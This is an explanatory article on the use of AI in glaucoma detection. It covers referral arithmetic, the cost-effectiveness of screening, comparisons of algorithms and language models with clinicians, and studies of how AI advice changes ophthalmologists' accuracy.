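| | True referrals | False referrals | Missed cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% prevalence, sensitivity 78%, specificity 95% | 156 | 490 | 44 | 24% |
| 2% prevalence, sensitivity 75%, specificity 91% | 150 | 882 | 50 | 15% |
| 6% prevalence, sensitivity 78%, specificity 95% | 468 | 470 | 132 | 50% |

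The less accurate test finds six fewer cases but sends 392 more healthy people to hospital. The second number is much larger because the difference of four percentage points in specificity applies to 9,800 people, while the difference of three points in sensitivity applies to only 200.

The change from 2% to 6% prevalence has nothing to do with the quality of the test. There are three times as many people with glaucoma to find, so true referrals triple. The number without glaucoma falls only slightly, from 9,800 to 9,400, so false referrals hardly change. The general formula is:

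positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The same optometrist or AI system would therefore seem much more reliable in a practice with many older patients than in one with mostly young patients. A positive predictive value from a specialist clinic, where glaucoma is common, also does not apply to a high-street practice.

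The phrase "false-positive rate" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. In studies of referral, it usually means the share of referred patients who turn out not to have the disease, which is 76% in the first row of the table. In statistics, it normally means the share of people without the disease whom the test flags, which is 5% in the same row.

The Association of Optometrists uses similar arithmetic to defend its members. Among 10,000 people, at 2% prevalence, a test with 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity would produce 196 true and 196 false referrals. The association concludes that optometrists need about 98% accuracy to keep false referrals down to half of the total, and that a 50% rate is therefore good. Such a rate does require very high specificity, but it does not require high sensitivity. An optometrist with 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity would make 100 true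 and 98 false referrals, almost the same proportion, while missing 100 of the 200 people with glaucoma. A hospital that looked only at the patients it received could not distinguish this optometrist from one with 98% sensitivity and specificity.

### How likely glaucoma must be to justify referral

Whether to refer a patient depends on the probability p that the patient has glaucoma and on how much harm each kind of error would do. Let C_FP be the extra harm from a false referral compared with not referring, and C_FN the extra harm from a miss compared with referring.

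If the clinician refers, the decision is wrong when the patient does not have glaucoma, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the clinician does not refer, the decision is wrong when the patient has it, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Referral is the better choice when:

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

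If missing a case of glaucoma and making a false referral are equally bad, the threshold for referral is a 50% chance of glaucoma. If a miss is 20 times worse, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The 2.5% rule in *Outcomes of Glaucoma Referrals in Adults Aged 18 to 40 Years* implies that a miss is 39 times worse.

With a 5% threshold, referrals can be good even when the positive predictive value is low. In all three rows of the table above, the average probability of glaucoma among the people flagged is much higher than 5%.

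There is no agreed figure for how much worse a missed case is than a false referral. Missing early glaucoma may do little harm if the patient has another eye test within two years, but a patient whose advanced disease is missed may lose their remaining sight. A false referral is worse when the queue is long. If overcrowding makes it twice as bad, so that a miss is only 10 times worse, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. The rule also needs a realistic probability, which an AI system's risk score may not provide.

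Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not measure these harms. The next table uses the same 10,000 people, 200 of whom have glaucoma. Each false referral counts as one unit of harm and each missed case as 20.

| | Missed cases | False referrals | Accuracy | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 44 | 490 | 94.7% | 1,370 |
| Clinician B | 134 | 400 | 94.7% | 3,080 |
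| Refer nobody | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | 4,000 |

Clinicians A and B both make 534 errors, so they are equally accurate, but B's decisions do more than twice as much harm. Referring nobody gives the highest accuracy and the most harm. An AI system that raised a clinician's accuracy could therefore leave patients worse off if it prevented false referrals but caused more misses. A system that lowered accuracy could also leave patients better off if it prevented misses but caused more false referrals. To judge the effect of AI advice, researchers need to report false referrals and misses separately and, for urgency, how many levels each decision was off.

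### Whether to screen everyone

Screening the whole population would find more cases early, but it would apply an imperfect test to millions of healthy people. AI could make the test cheap, leaving hospital examinations as a large part of the cost.

Boverhof, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Population-Wide Screening Program*, modelled a screening programme for the Netherlands that would invite everyone aged 50 to 75 for a fundus photograph every five years. AI would read the photographs, and ophthalmologists would examine the people it flagged. The researchers compared this with current practice by simulating how glaucoma would progress over people's lifetimes, with and without treatment.

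The model assumed that the AI had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, that half of those invited would have the photograph, and that 60% of those flagged would go to the ophthalmologist. Under these assumptions, a single round would bring only about a quarter of the people with glaucoma to an ophthalmologist (0.50 × 0.85 × 0.60). Most of the rest would be missed because they did not attend for the photograph or the ophthalmologist visit, which better software would not change.

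Even so, screening found 1.6 times as many cases as current practice and reduced the time spent with visual impairment by an average of 0.8 months per person invited. It cost an extra €284 per person and gained 0.014 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to one year in full health. The researchers put the cost at €19,311 per quality-adjusted life year, just below their threshold of €20,000, with a 51.2% probability that the true figure was below it. The result is so close to the threshold that rounding can change which side it falls on, and dividing the two published averages gives about €20,300.

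The result depended most on how fast glaucoma progresses, how much visual impairment reduces quality of life, and what that impairment costs society. In a summary for the magazine Eye News, Selvamogan notes that the AI's specificity mattered more than its sensitivity. The figures for the 10,000 people suggest why. If 2% of them had glaucoma and attendance was as in the model, ophthalmologists would examine 51 people with the disease and 147 without it in each round. Raising sensitivity from 85% to 90% would find only three more cases, while raising specificity from 95% to 98% would avoid 88 needless examinations.

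Models for other countries are less favourable. *Health care cost and benefits of artificial intelligence-assisted population-based glaucoma screening* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2021) simulated 19,395 people aged 65 and over in a Chinese county and considered only angle-closure glaucoma, in which tissue blocks the eye's drainage channel. After 15 years, 18 people were blind in one or both eyes with screening and 27 without it, but the savings from preventing disease never covered the extra cost of about $435,000. *Seizing the silent vision loss*, a study of screening in India, found that none of its strategies was cost-effective, including those that used AI. *Artificial intelligence-based glaucoma screening in primary care* (2026) uses data from a trial in Portugal in which people are having the test.

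Public bodies in Britain and the United States have not endorsed screening for glaucoma. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British government, does not recommend it for adults. In its 2019 review, the committee was not convinced that the available tests were accurate enough or that screening would improve outcomes compared with current care. It expected to complete the next review in 2022 or 2023, but its website still lists the 2019 review as the latest. Stephen Kinnock, a health minister, repeated the committee's position in Parliament in May 2025 and advised everyone to have a sight test at least every two years.

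In 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts, concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against screening adults aged 40 and over who have no symptoms. It accepted that tests can detect glaucoma and that treatment slows it. In seven trials, eye drops reduced the risk of progression by about a third, or 4.8 percentage points. But the trials had not shown that treatment improved quality of life, perhaps because they were too short for a disease that develops over decades. Screening would also lead to some people being treated for glaucoma that would never have affected their daily lives.

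The task force found only one trial that compared screening with no screening. It involved 616 frail people with an average age of 81, some of whom had an optometrist's examination that included tests for glaucoma. After a year, the two groups had similar vision, and those examined were 31% more likely to have fallen, for reasons that remain unclear. Such a short trial in such old people provides little evidence about screening at 50, and the task force called for longer trials that use modern scans and measure whether people keep their sight.

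## How algorithms and clinicians compare when each works alone

Researchers can measure how accurate an AI system and clinicians are on their own by having each assess the same eyes separately. The results are not enough to establish how accurate clinicians are with AI support, because that also depends on what they do with the AI's advice.

AI systems do well in most published tests. *Deep Learning in Glaucoma Detection and Progression Prediction* (Lee, 2025) combined the results of 48 studies and found an average sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 93% for fundus photographs, and 90% and 87% for OCT scans. The systems were less accurate on data from outside the collections used to develop them. The averages for photographs are higher than the 55% sensitivity and 92% specificity of the doctors in Watanabe and colleagues' study, but those doctors judged different eyes, and glaucoma is easier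 to see in some sets of photographs than in others.

### Judging the whole photograph

In an early direct comparison, an algorithm and clinicians were about equally accurate. *Evaluation of an AI system for the automated detection of glaucoma* (2019) tested Pegasus, a system from the London company Visulytix, on 94 stereoscopic photographs, which give the viewer a sense of depth. Earlier studies had asked 243 European ophthalmologists and 208 British optometrists to judge the same photographs. Pegasus was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the average ophthalmologist and 80% for the average optometrist. The differences were not statistically significant.

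A gap of three percentage points is about three of the 94 photographs. The 95% confidence interval for Pegasus ran from 77.5% to 89.2%, so the study found no clear difference between software and clinicians but could not show that they were equally good. Individual clinicians varied much more than the group averages did. When ophthalmologists saw a photograph again, their agreement with their own earlier verdict ranged from a kappa of −0.13, which is worse than chance, to a perfect 1.00. Pegasus had a kappa of 0.74, compared with averages of 0.70 for ophthalmologists and 0.71 for optometrists. Because Pegasus is a fixed network, it should have reached 1.00 on identical files, so the repeated photographs probably differed slightly, perhaps because they were scanned separately.

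In the 2024 paper *Performance of a Deep Learning System and Performance of Optometrists*, an AI system performed worse than 11 Australian optometrists at judging 900 fundus photographs from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers aged 40 to 69 at recruitment. The AI was trained on 31,745 photographs from a Chinese population. On another 8,000 photographs from the same Chinese collection, it reached a sensitivity of 95.6% and a specificity of 92.0%.

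Two glaucoma specialists graded the British photographs as "certain", "suspect" or "unlikely", and a third settled their 233 disagreements. "Certain" and "suspect" both counted as referable. The paper reports totals for all 9,900 optometrist readings, so the table shows those totals divided by 11, which gives the average for one set of 900 photographs.

| | AI | Average optometrist |
|---|---|---|
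| Referable, flagged | 98 | 191 |
| Referable, missed | 196 | 103 |
| Not referable, flagged | 16 | 88 |
| Not referable, not flagged | 590 | 518 |
| Sensitivity | 33.3% | 65.1% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 85.5% |

The AI missed almost twice as many referable cases as the average optometrist but raised fewer than a fifth as many false alarms. Overall accuracy was similar, at 76% for the AI and 79% for the optometrists, although the optometrists would have sent far more patients to hospital. One paragraph of the paper gives the optometrists a true-positive rate of 33%, and the discussion calls the AI and the optometrists "comparable", but the counts support a true-positive rate of 65.1% for the optometrists. On the narrower task of recognising "certain" glaucoma, the AI and the average optometrist each identified about 14 of the 49 photographs.

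Even the 33.3% sensitivity may be too high for UK Biobank as a whole. The researchers selected photographs partly based on the AI's output, taking 114 that it had flagged and 786 that it had not. Flagged photographs therefore made up about 13% of the sample, compared with about 5% of UK Biobank according to the researchers' planning figures. Adjusting the counts to that lower share gives a sensitivity of about 16% and a specificity of about 99%, assuming the photographs within each group were chosen at random.

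### Measuring the cup

Two comparisons from 2025, both based on the cup-to-disc ratio, favoured the AI. The larger used data from the EPIC-Norfolk Eye Study, a population study in England. According to HealthDay (2025), Anthony Khawaja of University College London and colleagues had data on 6,304 people, 696 of whom had glaucoma or suspected glaucoma in at least one eye. Trained graders and an AI model each estimated the vertical cup-to-disc ratio from photographs, and the researchers compared how well the two sets of estimates separated eyes with glaucoma from the rest.

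The study used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen eye with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen eye without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AI's estimates had an AUROC of 0.88 for right eyes and 0.90 for left eyes, compared with 0.79 and 0.81 for the graders' estimates. In August 2026, Harp's *AI outperforms human graders at spotting glaucoma from eye photos* reported the same conclusion from a British population study, apparently this one.

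This is a clear advantage in a large sample, and participants in a population study resemble the people a screening programme would test more closely than hospital patients do. But the graders measured only one ratio, whereas an optometrist would also consider the size of the disc and other signs of damage. The AI may have had an advantage because a network that produces a ratio can still respond to other features of the photograph. The AUROC also covers every threshold, so it doesn't show how many patients either method would refer.

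Los Angeles County's health service photographs the eyes of about 1,750 patients with diabetes each month. Optometrists read the photographs, mainly to find diabetic damage to the retina, but they also flag "referable glaucoma", which the programme defines as a cup-to-disc ratio of at least 0.6. In *Comparison of Deep Learning and Clinician Performance for Detecting Referable Glaucoma*, Nguyen, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) developed a neural network to automate the glaucoma check. They used photographs of 5,616 patients, with the optometrists' verdicts as labels, and tested the network on 500 other patients, half of whom the optometrists had flagged.

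Thirteen clinicians (four glaucoma specialists, eight other ophthalmologists and one optometrist) graded the same test photographs. Each received 160 example photographs beforehand, 20 for each cup-to-disc ratio from 0.2 to 0.9. Three of the glaucoma specialists also formed the expert panel, whose majority verdict was a reference standard.

| Measured against the expert panel | Sensitivity | Specificity |
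|---|---|---|
| AI | 89% | 83% |
| 13 clinicians, lowest to highest | 33–99% | 68–98% |
| Glaucoma specialist outside the panel | 98% | 79% |
| Six county optometrists, lowest to highest | 78–100% | 32–87% |

Experience did not predict how well the 13 clinicians performed, though a moderate effect could go undetected in a group this small. The figures for the six county optometrists come from their original verdicts, and each had graded only 70 to 150 of the test images.

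Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the AI matched or exceeded all the clinicians, but this depends on considering the whole range of thresholds the AI could use. At the threshold in the table, the specialist outside the panel missed fewer patients than the AI but raised slightly more false alarms, a trade-off many services would prefer. The three specialists on the panel helped set the correct answers, so their scores are probably too high.

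A ratio of 0.6 also doesn't establish that a patient has glaucoma. Between 2016 and 2018, the programme referred 817 patients for a glaucoma examination. Of the 534 who attended, 131 (25%) had glaucoma. An AI that copied the optometrists perfectly would also repeat their false alarms. The AI would probably need a higher threshold too, because with a specificity of 83% it would wrongly flag nearly 300 of the 1,750 patients photographed each month, unless the test patients were unusually hard to classify. The optometrists referred about 23 patients a month, if the 817 referrals cover three full years. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that flags would be less reliable in practice than in a test set where half the patients were positive.

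### Why the results differ

The AI's threshold explains part of the Australian result. The AI flagged 114 of the 900 photographs, while the average optometrist flagged 279 and the specialists 294. The published results don't show whether the AI would have matched the optometrists at a lower threshold. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.654 for the AI and 0.753 for the optometrists, but these figures are only the average of sensitivity and specificity at the one threshold used. For the AI, (33.3% + 97.4%) / 2 = 65.4%.

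The choice of threshold can greatly change how many glaucoma cases an algorithm finds. *Artificial intelligence in glaucoma*, a review, describes a network that Fan and colleagues tested on an external dataset of 9,473 photographs. The network found 52% of the glaucoma cases when specificity was set at 85%, but only 30% when it was set at 95%. Even 52% is low, which suggests that the network did not transfer well to new data.

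AI often does worse in a new setting. *A generalizable deep learning regression model for automated glaucoma screening* attributes this to differences in glaucoma prevalence, cameras and the standard for diagnosis. The Los Angeles AI was tested under conditions similar to those it was trained in, because both sets of photographs came from the same programme. The AI in the Australian study was trained on Chinese eyes and tested on British ones, and the standard for diagnosis also differed. Anatomical differences between ethnic groups may explain some of the drop in sensitivity, as that study suggests, but it cannot separate their effect from those of the other changes.

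The reference standard may matter more. Of the 786 photographs that the AI did not flag, the Australian specialists judged 196 (25%) to be referable. That is a high share for middle-aged volunteers, few of whom would be expected to have glaucoma. The AI's training labels followed a written rule, which classed a disc as suspect if the cup-to-disc ratio was at least 0.7, the rim was very thin, or there was a haemorrhage or a defect in the nerve fibre layer. If the specialists suspected glaucoma on weaker evidence, many of the photographs that the AI "missed" would have been labelled normal under that rule. The optometrists practised in the same country as the specialists and may have shared their lower threshold.

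Labels from other tests reduce this problem, because neither the AI nor the clinicians then gain by sharing the graders' habits in reading photographs. *AI-Assisted Glaucoma Triage for Screening* (Bolo, Shaji and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with four glaucoma specialists at sorting photographs by severity, and took the correct answers from visual field tests and clinical notes. *Artificial Intelligence to Aid Glaucoma Diagnosis and Monitoring* describes a similar comparison between an algorithm and two experts, with repeatable visual field loss as the standard.

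Results also depend on which people the AI is compared with and what they were asked to do. The graders in Norfolk measured a ratio, the optometrists in Australia judged whether glaucoma was present, and a screening trial in Lisbon used six experts. In Los Angeles, one clinician found 33% of cases and another found 99%, so an AI with 89% sensitivity would have found far more cases than the first and fewer than the second. A claim that AI "beats clinicians" therefore means little without the range of the clinicians' results.

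### General-purpose models

All the systems described so far analyze images of the eye. General-purpose language models such as ChatGPT can also interpret test results, without special training in ophthalmology. Early comparisons with doctors gave conflicting results. HealthDay's *AI Outperforms Glaucoma, Retina Specialists for Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reported a study in which evaluators rated a chatbot's answers above those of specialists. But Ophthalmology 360's *Can AI Outperform Ophthalmologists in Diagnosing Glaucoma* described a comparison on 26 glaucoma cases in which GPT-4o scored 5.5 for the accuracy of its main diagnosis, while the best doctor scored 8.0.

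A 2026 study by Huang and colleagues had better results. They gave ChatGPT visual field and OCT data from 204 eyes (Wang, Lin and Yang, 2026, *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding*). It reached a sensitivity of 96.0%, a specificity of 83.7% and an AUROC of 0.899. ChatGPT received no images or patient history (Harris and Cohen, 2026, *Doctor, I Have a Question*). Two glaucoma specialists who had reviewed the full medical record provided the reference diagnosis.

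The sensitivity is uncertain because few of the cases had glaucoma. Together with the overall accuracy of 85.2%, the published percentages imply that there were only about 25 such cases, and that ChatGPT would have found 24 of them, missed one and raised about 29 false alarms. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 80% to over 99%. About 88% of the cases did not have glaucoma, so a model that always answered "no glaucoma" would have been right 88% of the time. ChatGPT was right 99.3% of the time when it gave that answer, a result Harris and Cohen emphasise.

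Harris and Cohen's claim that the results match the accuracy of specialists is untested, because specialists provided the answers against which ChatGPT was scored. To test it, researchers would need to give other specialists the same limited data and score both in the same way. ChatGPT's performance did not differ significantly between people of different ancestry, but 25 cases divided among several groups could reveal only the largest differences.

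Ophthalmology 360's *Large language models show agreement with specialists in glaucoma classification study* describes a poster from the American Glaucoma Society's 2026 meeting that compares models and specialists more directly. Four models had to distinguish glaucoma from suspected glaucoma using visual fields, OCT scans, photographs and clinical measurements. The best, GPT-5 Pro, agreed with the diagnosis in the patient's chart 74.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the specialists. It agreed with the specialists 79.7% of the time. These figures are lower than those from Huang and colleagues, perhaps because glaucoma is harder to distinguish from suspected glaucoma than from a healthy eye.

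Across 37 studies of eye tests, Wang, Lin and Yang found that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT were usually more reliable at extracting measurements than at interpreting images. In a test on 60 visual field reports, ChatGPT extracted all the summary figures but sometimes assigned the damage to the wrong half of the field. Companies keep updating these models, so two studies of "ChatGPT" may have tested different systems.

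### What separate accuracy means for assisted decisions

An AI that is more accurate than a clinician may not improve the clinician's decisions. The effect depends on which cases each gets wrong and on whether the clinician can tell when to change their mind. The table shows an invented example of a clinician who judges 100 eyes with advice from either a strong AI or a weak one.

| Number of eyes out of 100 | Strong AI | Weak AI |
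|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 55 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 15 |
| Only the clinician right | 5 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 5 |
| **AI alone right** | **90** | **70** |
| **Clinician alone right** | **80** | **80** |
| Clinician switches to a right answer | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Clinician switches to a wrong answer | 4 of 5 | 3 of 25 |
| **Clinician with AI right** | **80** | **86** |

The strong AI makes few mistakes, but they look convincing. The clinician working alone would have avoided five of them, but accepts four of those five when using the AI. The clinician also rejects most of the advice that would have helped. The helpful advice they do accept only makes up for the mistakes they accept, so their accuracy stays at 80%, while the AI alone would have reached 90%.

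The weak AI makes many more mistakes, but the clinician recognises most of them. For example, it might flag large discs that the clinician knows are healthy. It might also detect faint thinning of the nerve fibre layer that the clinician tends to overlook. The clinician gains nine correct answers and loses three, so accuracy rises to 86%, higher than either achieves alone. Each AI system is right about 15 eyes that the clinician gets wrong, so neither could raise the clinician's accuracy above 95%.

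The Australian results give some idea of how much the AI's and optometrists' errors overlap in practice. *Performance of a Deep Learning System and Performance of Optometrists* compares the AI's verdicts directly with the optometrists' and reports a figure of 81.2%. The paper calls this the AI's sensitivity, but the figure matches the counts only if it is the share of the AI's flags that the optometrists also raised. The average optometrist therefore did not flag about 21 of the 114 photographs that the AI flagged. Since 16 of the AI's flags were false alarms, between 5 and 21 of the photographs that only the AI flagged were referable cases.

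If the optometrists had also referred everyone the AI flagged, their sensitivity would have risen from 65% to between 67% and 72%, with up to 16 more false alarms per 900 photographs. The gain is small because the AI also missed at least 79% of the cases that the optometrists missed. The specialists' most common reasons for suspecting glaucoma were a large cup and local thinning of the rim, both in the cases the AI missed and in those the optometrists missed.

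## How AI advice changes ophthalmologists' accuracy

In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma* (2025), Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues compared doctors' decisions with and without simulated AI advice in Japan. They told the doctors that the system was highly accurate, but they wrote its verdicts themselves, so they controlled how often it was wrong. They based the study's design on an earlier experiment on skin lesions, in which few general practitioners disagreed with a fictitious AI when it was wrong.

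### Simulated advice in Japan

The analysis covered 45 ophthalmologists, divided into experts, who had a specialist qualification and at least five years' experience, and trainees, who were still working towards the qualification. They all judged the same 120 fundus photographs from one hospital. Thirty of the eyes had no glaucoma, and 30 each had mild, moderate and severe glaucoma by the usual bands of mean deviation. The doctors had 30 seconds to choose one of the four grades, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. An answer one grade off counted as wrong.

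At least a week later, the doctors judged the photographs again in a new random order, this time with the simulated AI grade on the screen. The advice was wrong for 30% of the photographs, always by one grade.

| True grade | Wrong advice |
|---|---|
| No glaucoma | "Mild" for 30% |
| Mild | "No glaucoma" for 15%, "moderate" for 15% |
| Moderate | "Mild" for 15%, "severe" for 15% |
| Severe | "Moderate" for 30% |

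The simulated system's advice never described an eye with moderate or severe glaucoma as healthy. About 14 of its 36 wrong suggestions were wrong about whether the eye had glaucoma, and the rest were wrong only about severity. For detecting glaucoma regardless of severity, the system had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%.

With AI advice, the doctors' accuracy rose from 48.4% to 59.6%. Trainees gained 14.2 percentage points and experts 8.6. Accuracy improved for all three grades of glaucoma but not for healthy eyes, which the doctors had judged most accurately without help. They still scored below the 70% they would have reached by copying every suggestion. The optometrists studied by Gomez and colleagues also did worse with AI than the AI did alone.

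The next table shows how often the doctors were right in the second reading, depending on whether the advice was right.

| | Trainees, right advice | Trainees, wrong advice | Experts, right advice | Experts, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 66.5% | 41.5% | 62.3% | 52.7% |
| No glaucoma | 84.6% | 51.5% | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Mild | 55.6% | 37.3% | 49.0% | 42.1% |
| Moderate | 55.3% | 39.9% | 43.8% | 36.2% |
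| Severe | 70.5% | 37.7% | 66.8% | 51.5% |

The row for healthy eyes matters most for over-referral. When the system wrongly suggested mild glaucoma, trainees saw glaucoma in 48.5% of healthy eyes, compared with 15.4% when the advice was right. For experts, the figures were 19.0% and 10.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on under-referral is less clear because Kashiwagi and colleagues group the mild cases that the system called healthy with those it called moderate, and only calling a mild case healthy could lead a doctor to send the patient home.

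The experiment also suggests how much the quality of the system matters to each group. Suppose doctors responded to each right or wrong suggestion as they did here, however often the system made mistakes. Their overall accuracy would then be:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Trainees | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| 30% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 57.5% |

Trainees would do better than experts only if the system were wrong less than about 27% of the time. In practice, doctors would probably become more sceptical of a system that kept making mistakes, so the bottom row may be too pessimistic.

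### Decision times and errors in the article

The doctors were faster with the advice, averaging 9.0 seconds per photograph instead of 10.8. Experts went from 10.4 seconds to 9.4. The article gives the trainees' times as 8.4 seconds without the advice and 11.4 with it, but describes the change as an improvement. The two figures must be reversed, because only a fall from 11.4 to 8.4 fits the averages for all doctors.

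Doctors took longer to decide when the advice was wrong (9.3 seconds) than when it was right (8.5 seconds). Some may have noticed that the advice conflicted with their own judgement and looked again. Kashiwagi and colleagues report a difference of 1.64 seconds for experts and 1.32 seconds for trainees. Both are larger than the overall difference of 0.8 seconds, so at least one of the three figures is probably wrong.

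The article also contradicts itself about experts. According to the text, their accuracy did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. This is true within each grade, but the article's table gives a P value of 0.017 for all photographs together, below the study's threshold of 0.05. The advice therefore seems to have influenced experts too, though much less than trainees.

A questionnaire after the experiment asked participants how much the advice had influenced them. In the published table, experts report more influence than trainees, but in the text, trainees report more. The table's two labels are probably swapped, because the percentages in its "expert" row fit a group of 18 and those in its "trainee" row fit a group of 26, whereas the other questions fit 26 experts and 18 trainees. With the labels corrected, 83% of trainees and 69% of experts felt a mild or strong influence.

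### A Chinese system that also uses OCT

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *A three-tier AI solution for equitable glaucoma diagnosis*, tested doctors with the output of a real system. Multi-Glau has a separate part for each tier of China's hospitals:

- In primary hospitals, it screens for glaucoma using age, sex, eye pressure, sharpness of vision and the cup-to-disc ratio.
- In secondary hospitals, it sorts visual field damage into "early" and "serious", even when some images are missing.
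- In the largest hospitals, it sorts the damage into four grades using OCT scans, fundus images and clinical measurements. The best version was right in 82.6% of test cases from the hospital that supplied the training data, and in 70–73% of cases from two other hospitals.

Nine ophthalmologists, three each at junior, intermediate and senior level, judged 100 cases, then judged them again after seeing Multi-Glau's output, which included heat maps of the areas that most influenced its result. In all three tasks, the doctors changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Their answers improved most in the four-grade task, and the system had more effect on cases with severe loss. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Multi-Glau detects subtle signs on OCT that doctors miss in advanced disease, when the nerve fibre layer is so thin that further loss is hard to see.

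The researchers also simulated a referral chain with 63 of the cases, following each from the secondary hospital's judgement to the final diagnosis.

| | Without Multi-Glau | With Multi-Glau |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the secondary hospital | 26 | 27 |
| Corrected at the final diagnosis | 3 (12%) | 18 (67%) |
| Still wrong | 23 | 9 |

The system did not reduce errors at the secondary hospital in this simulation. All of the benefit in the table came from the final diagnosis. The counts leave out any cases that were right at the secondary hospital but wrong in the final diagnosis, so the net benefit could be smaller.

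The task was also artificial because the doctors had to estimate visual field damage without seeing the visual field test, which the researchers used to define the right answer. A large hospital would normally have a visual field machine and could test the patient. Multi-Glau might be more useful where there is no machine or the patient cannot complete the test, but it is unclear whether the study included doctors from such places. One part of the article says the nine doctors came from all three tiers of hospital, but another says they all came from Xiangya Hospital, a large teaching hospital.

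### How much of the gain comes from a second look

In both studies, the doctors always judged the cases without AI first and with it second, and neither study had a group that judged them twice without AI. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice, as doctors became used to the task or remembered particular cases. Kashiwagi and colleagues acknowledge this. Their one-week gap and new random order made individual photographs harder to remember, but the doctors would still have been more familiar with the four grades by the second round.

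If practice alone would have raised accuracy in the Japanese experiment by x percentage points, the benefit of the advice would be 11.2 − x points rather than 11.2.

Wrong advice may have done harm, even though accuracy with it was 47.9%, not significantly lower than the 48.4% in the first reading. Practice might have raised the doctors' accuracy in the second reading even without advice. If so, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 0.5 points plus whatever practice would have added, assuming that those photographs were as difficult as the others. For example, if practice added 4 points, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, while the advice as a whole raised it by 7.2.

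The difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice is stronger evidence, because ophthalmologists received both in the second reading and practice should have affected them equally. It was 16 points overall, 25 for trainees and about 10 for experts.

Studies in other fields have the same difficulty. In *Artificial intelligence based prediction of first recurrence*, ophthalmologists judged scans of patients with macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, in five sessions with a one-day break after each. They received the AI's result only in the last session, after seeing the scans several times. A chest X-ray study, *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, used a more informative schedule in which six radiologists read every image without software and then with it, and repeated the procedure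 a month later with a different software setting. Comparing the two unassisted readings could show how much the radiologists improved through practice, although the researchers did not adjust their results for repeated exposure or reading order.

### Other differences from a clinic

The Japanese doctors trusted a system that was less reliable than they had reason to expect. If they had known that 30% of its grades were wrong, they might have followed fewer of them. This could have helped or harmed their accuracy, because they already rejected 36% of its correct grades.

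The ophthalmologists in the experiment also had only a photograph to work from. In a clinic, an ophthalmologist can check the AI's suggestion against the patient's eye pressure, OCT scan and visual field. These tests give better grounds for rejecting wrong advice and make right advice less necessary, so both kinds of advice would probably change accuracy less in a clinic than in the experiment.

The simulated mistakes may have been unusually easy to notice. Kashiwagi and colleagues made the system wrong equally often in every grade, whereas a real system tends to make mistakes on particular kinds of eye. If doctors also find those eyes difficult, they are less likely to spot the mistakes. But a real system can be wrong by more than one grade, and a large mistake may be obvious.

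Three quarters of the photographs in the Japanese study showed glaucoma, far more than in ordinary eye examinations. The overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how the advice would affect a practice in which nearly everyone is healthy. The trainees' false alarms would matter much more there than their improvement at grading severity.

### Giving different cases with and without AI

*A hierarchical deep learning approach with transparency and interpretability* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) avoided repeat readings by giving each doctor two different sets of 200 photographs from a Beijing hospital, half of them showing referable glaucoma. Half the doctors judged one set alone and the other with AI, and the rest did the reverse, so any difference in difficulty between the sets should have cancelled out. *Practical Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Glaucoma Diagnosis*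 (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2022) also used new photographs in each round of an experiment with four doctors.

Xu and colleagues' system displayed evidence for each diagnosis. It outlined the optic disc, the cup and any defects in the nerve fibre layer, and gave the average cup-to-disc ratio and a score for the shape of the rim. In a typical healthy eye, the rim is thickest at the bottom, followed by the top, the side nearest the nose and the side nearest the temple. The system also showed similar cases with known diagnoses and marked its own diagnosis as high or low confidence.

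Four senior ophthalmologists, four junior ophthalmologists and four briefly trained technicians took part. The junior doctors and the technicians had significantly higher sensitivity and specificity with the system. The senior doctors' specificity also rose significantly, but the rise in their sensitivity was not significant (P = 0.063). With the system, the senior group was more accurate on average than the system alone, unlike the doctors in Japan.

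The junior doctors' mistakes suggest how the explanations could help. Working alone, they missed at least 104 of 400 cases of referable glaucoma, so their sensitivity was at most 74%. The common causes were faint defects in the nerve fibre layer, local thinning of the rim that only the curve of the blood vessels revealed, and tilted discs in very short-sighted eyes. The system displayed a clue to the right answer for 90 of these 104 misses and for 28 of 35 false alarms caused by large but healthy cups. However, these counts don't show whether a doctor would have used the clue.

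The confidence label may be the most useful of these features. In a larger test on 6,301 photographs, the system marked 27% of its verdicts as low confidence, and these included 218 of its 321 errors (68%). A doctor who followed the confident verdicts and checked the others carefully would have had a good chance of catching many of its mistakes.

Two features of the study probably made the system look more helpful than it would be in a clinic. Two specialists set the right answers by grading the photographs alone, and the researchers excluded images on which they disagreed. One specialist had also drawn the outlines that the system learned from, so a doctor who followed the system would have moved closer to that specialist's judgment. The doctors also saw the system's verdict and explanations together, so the study cannot show how much the explanations added.

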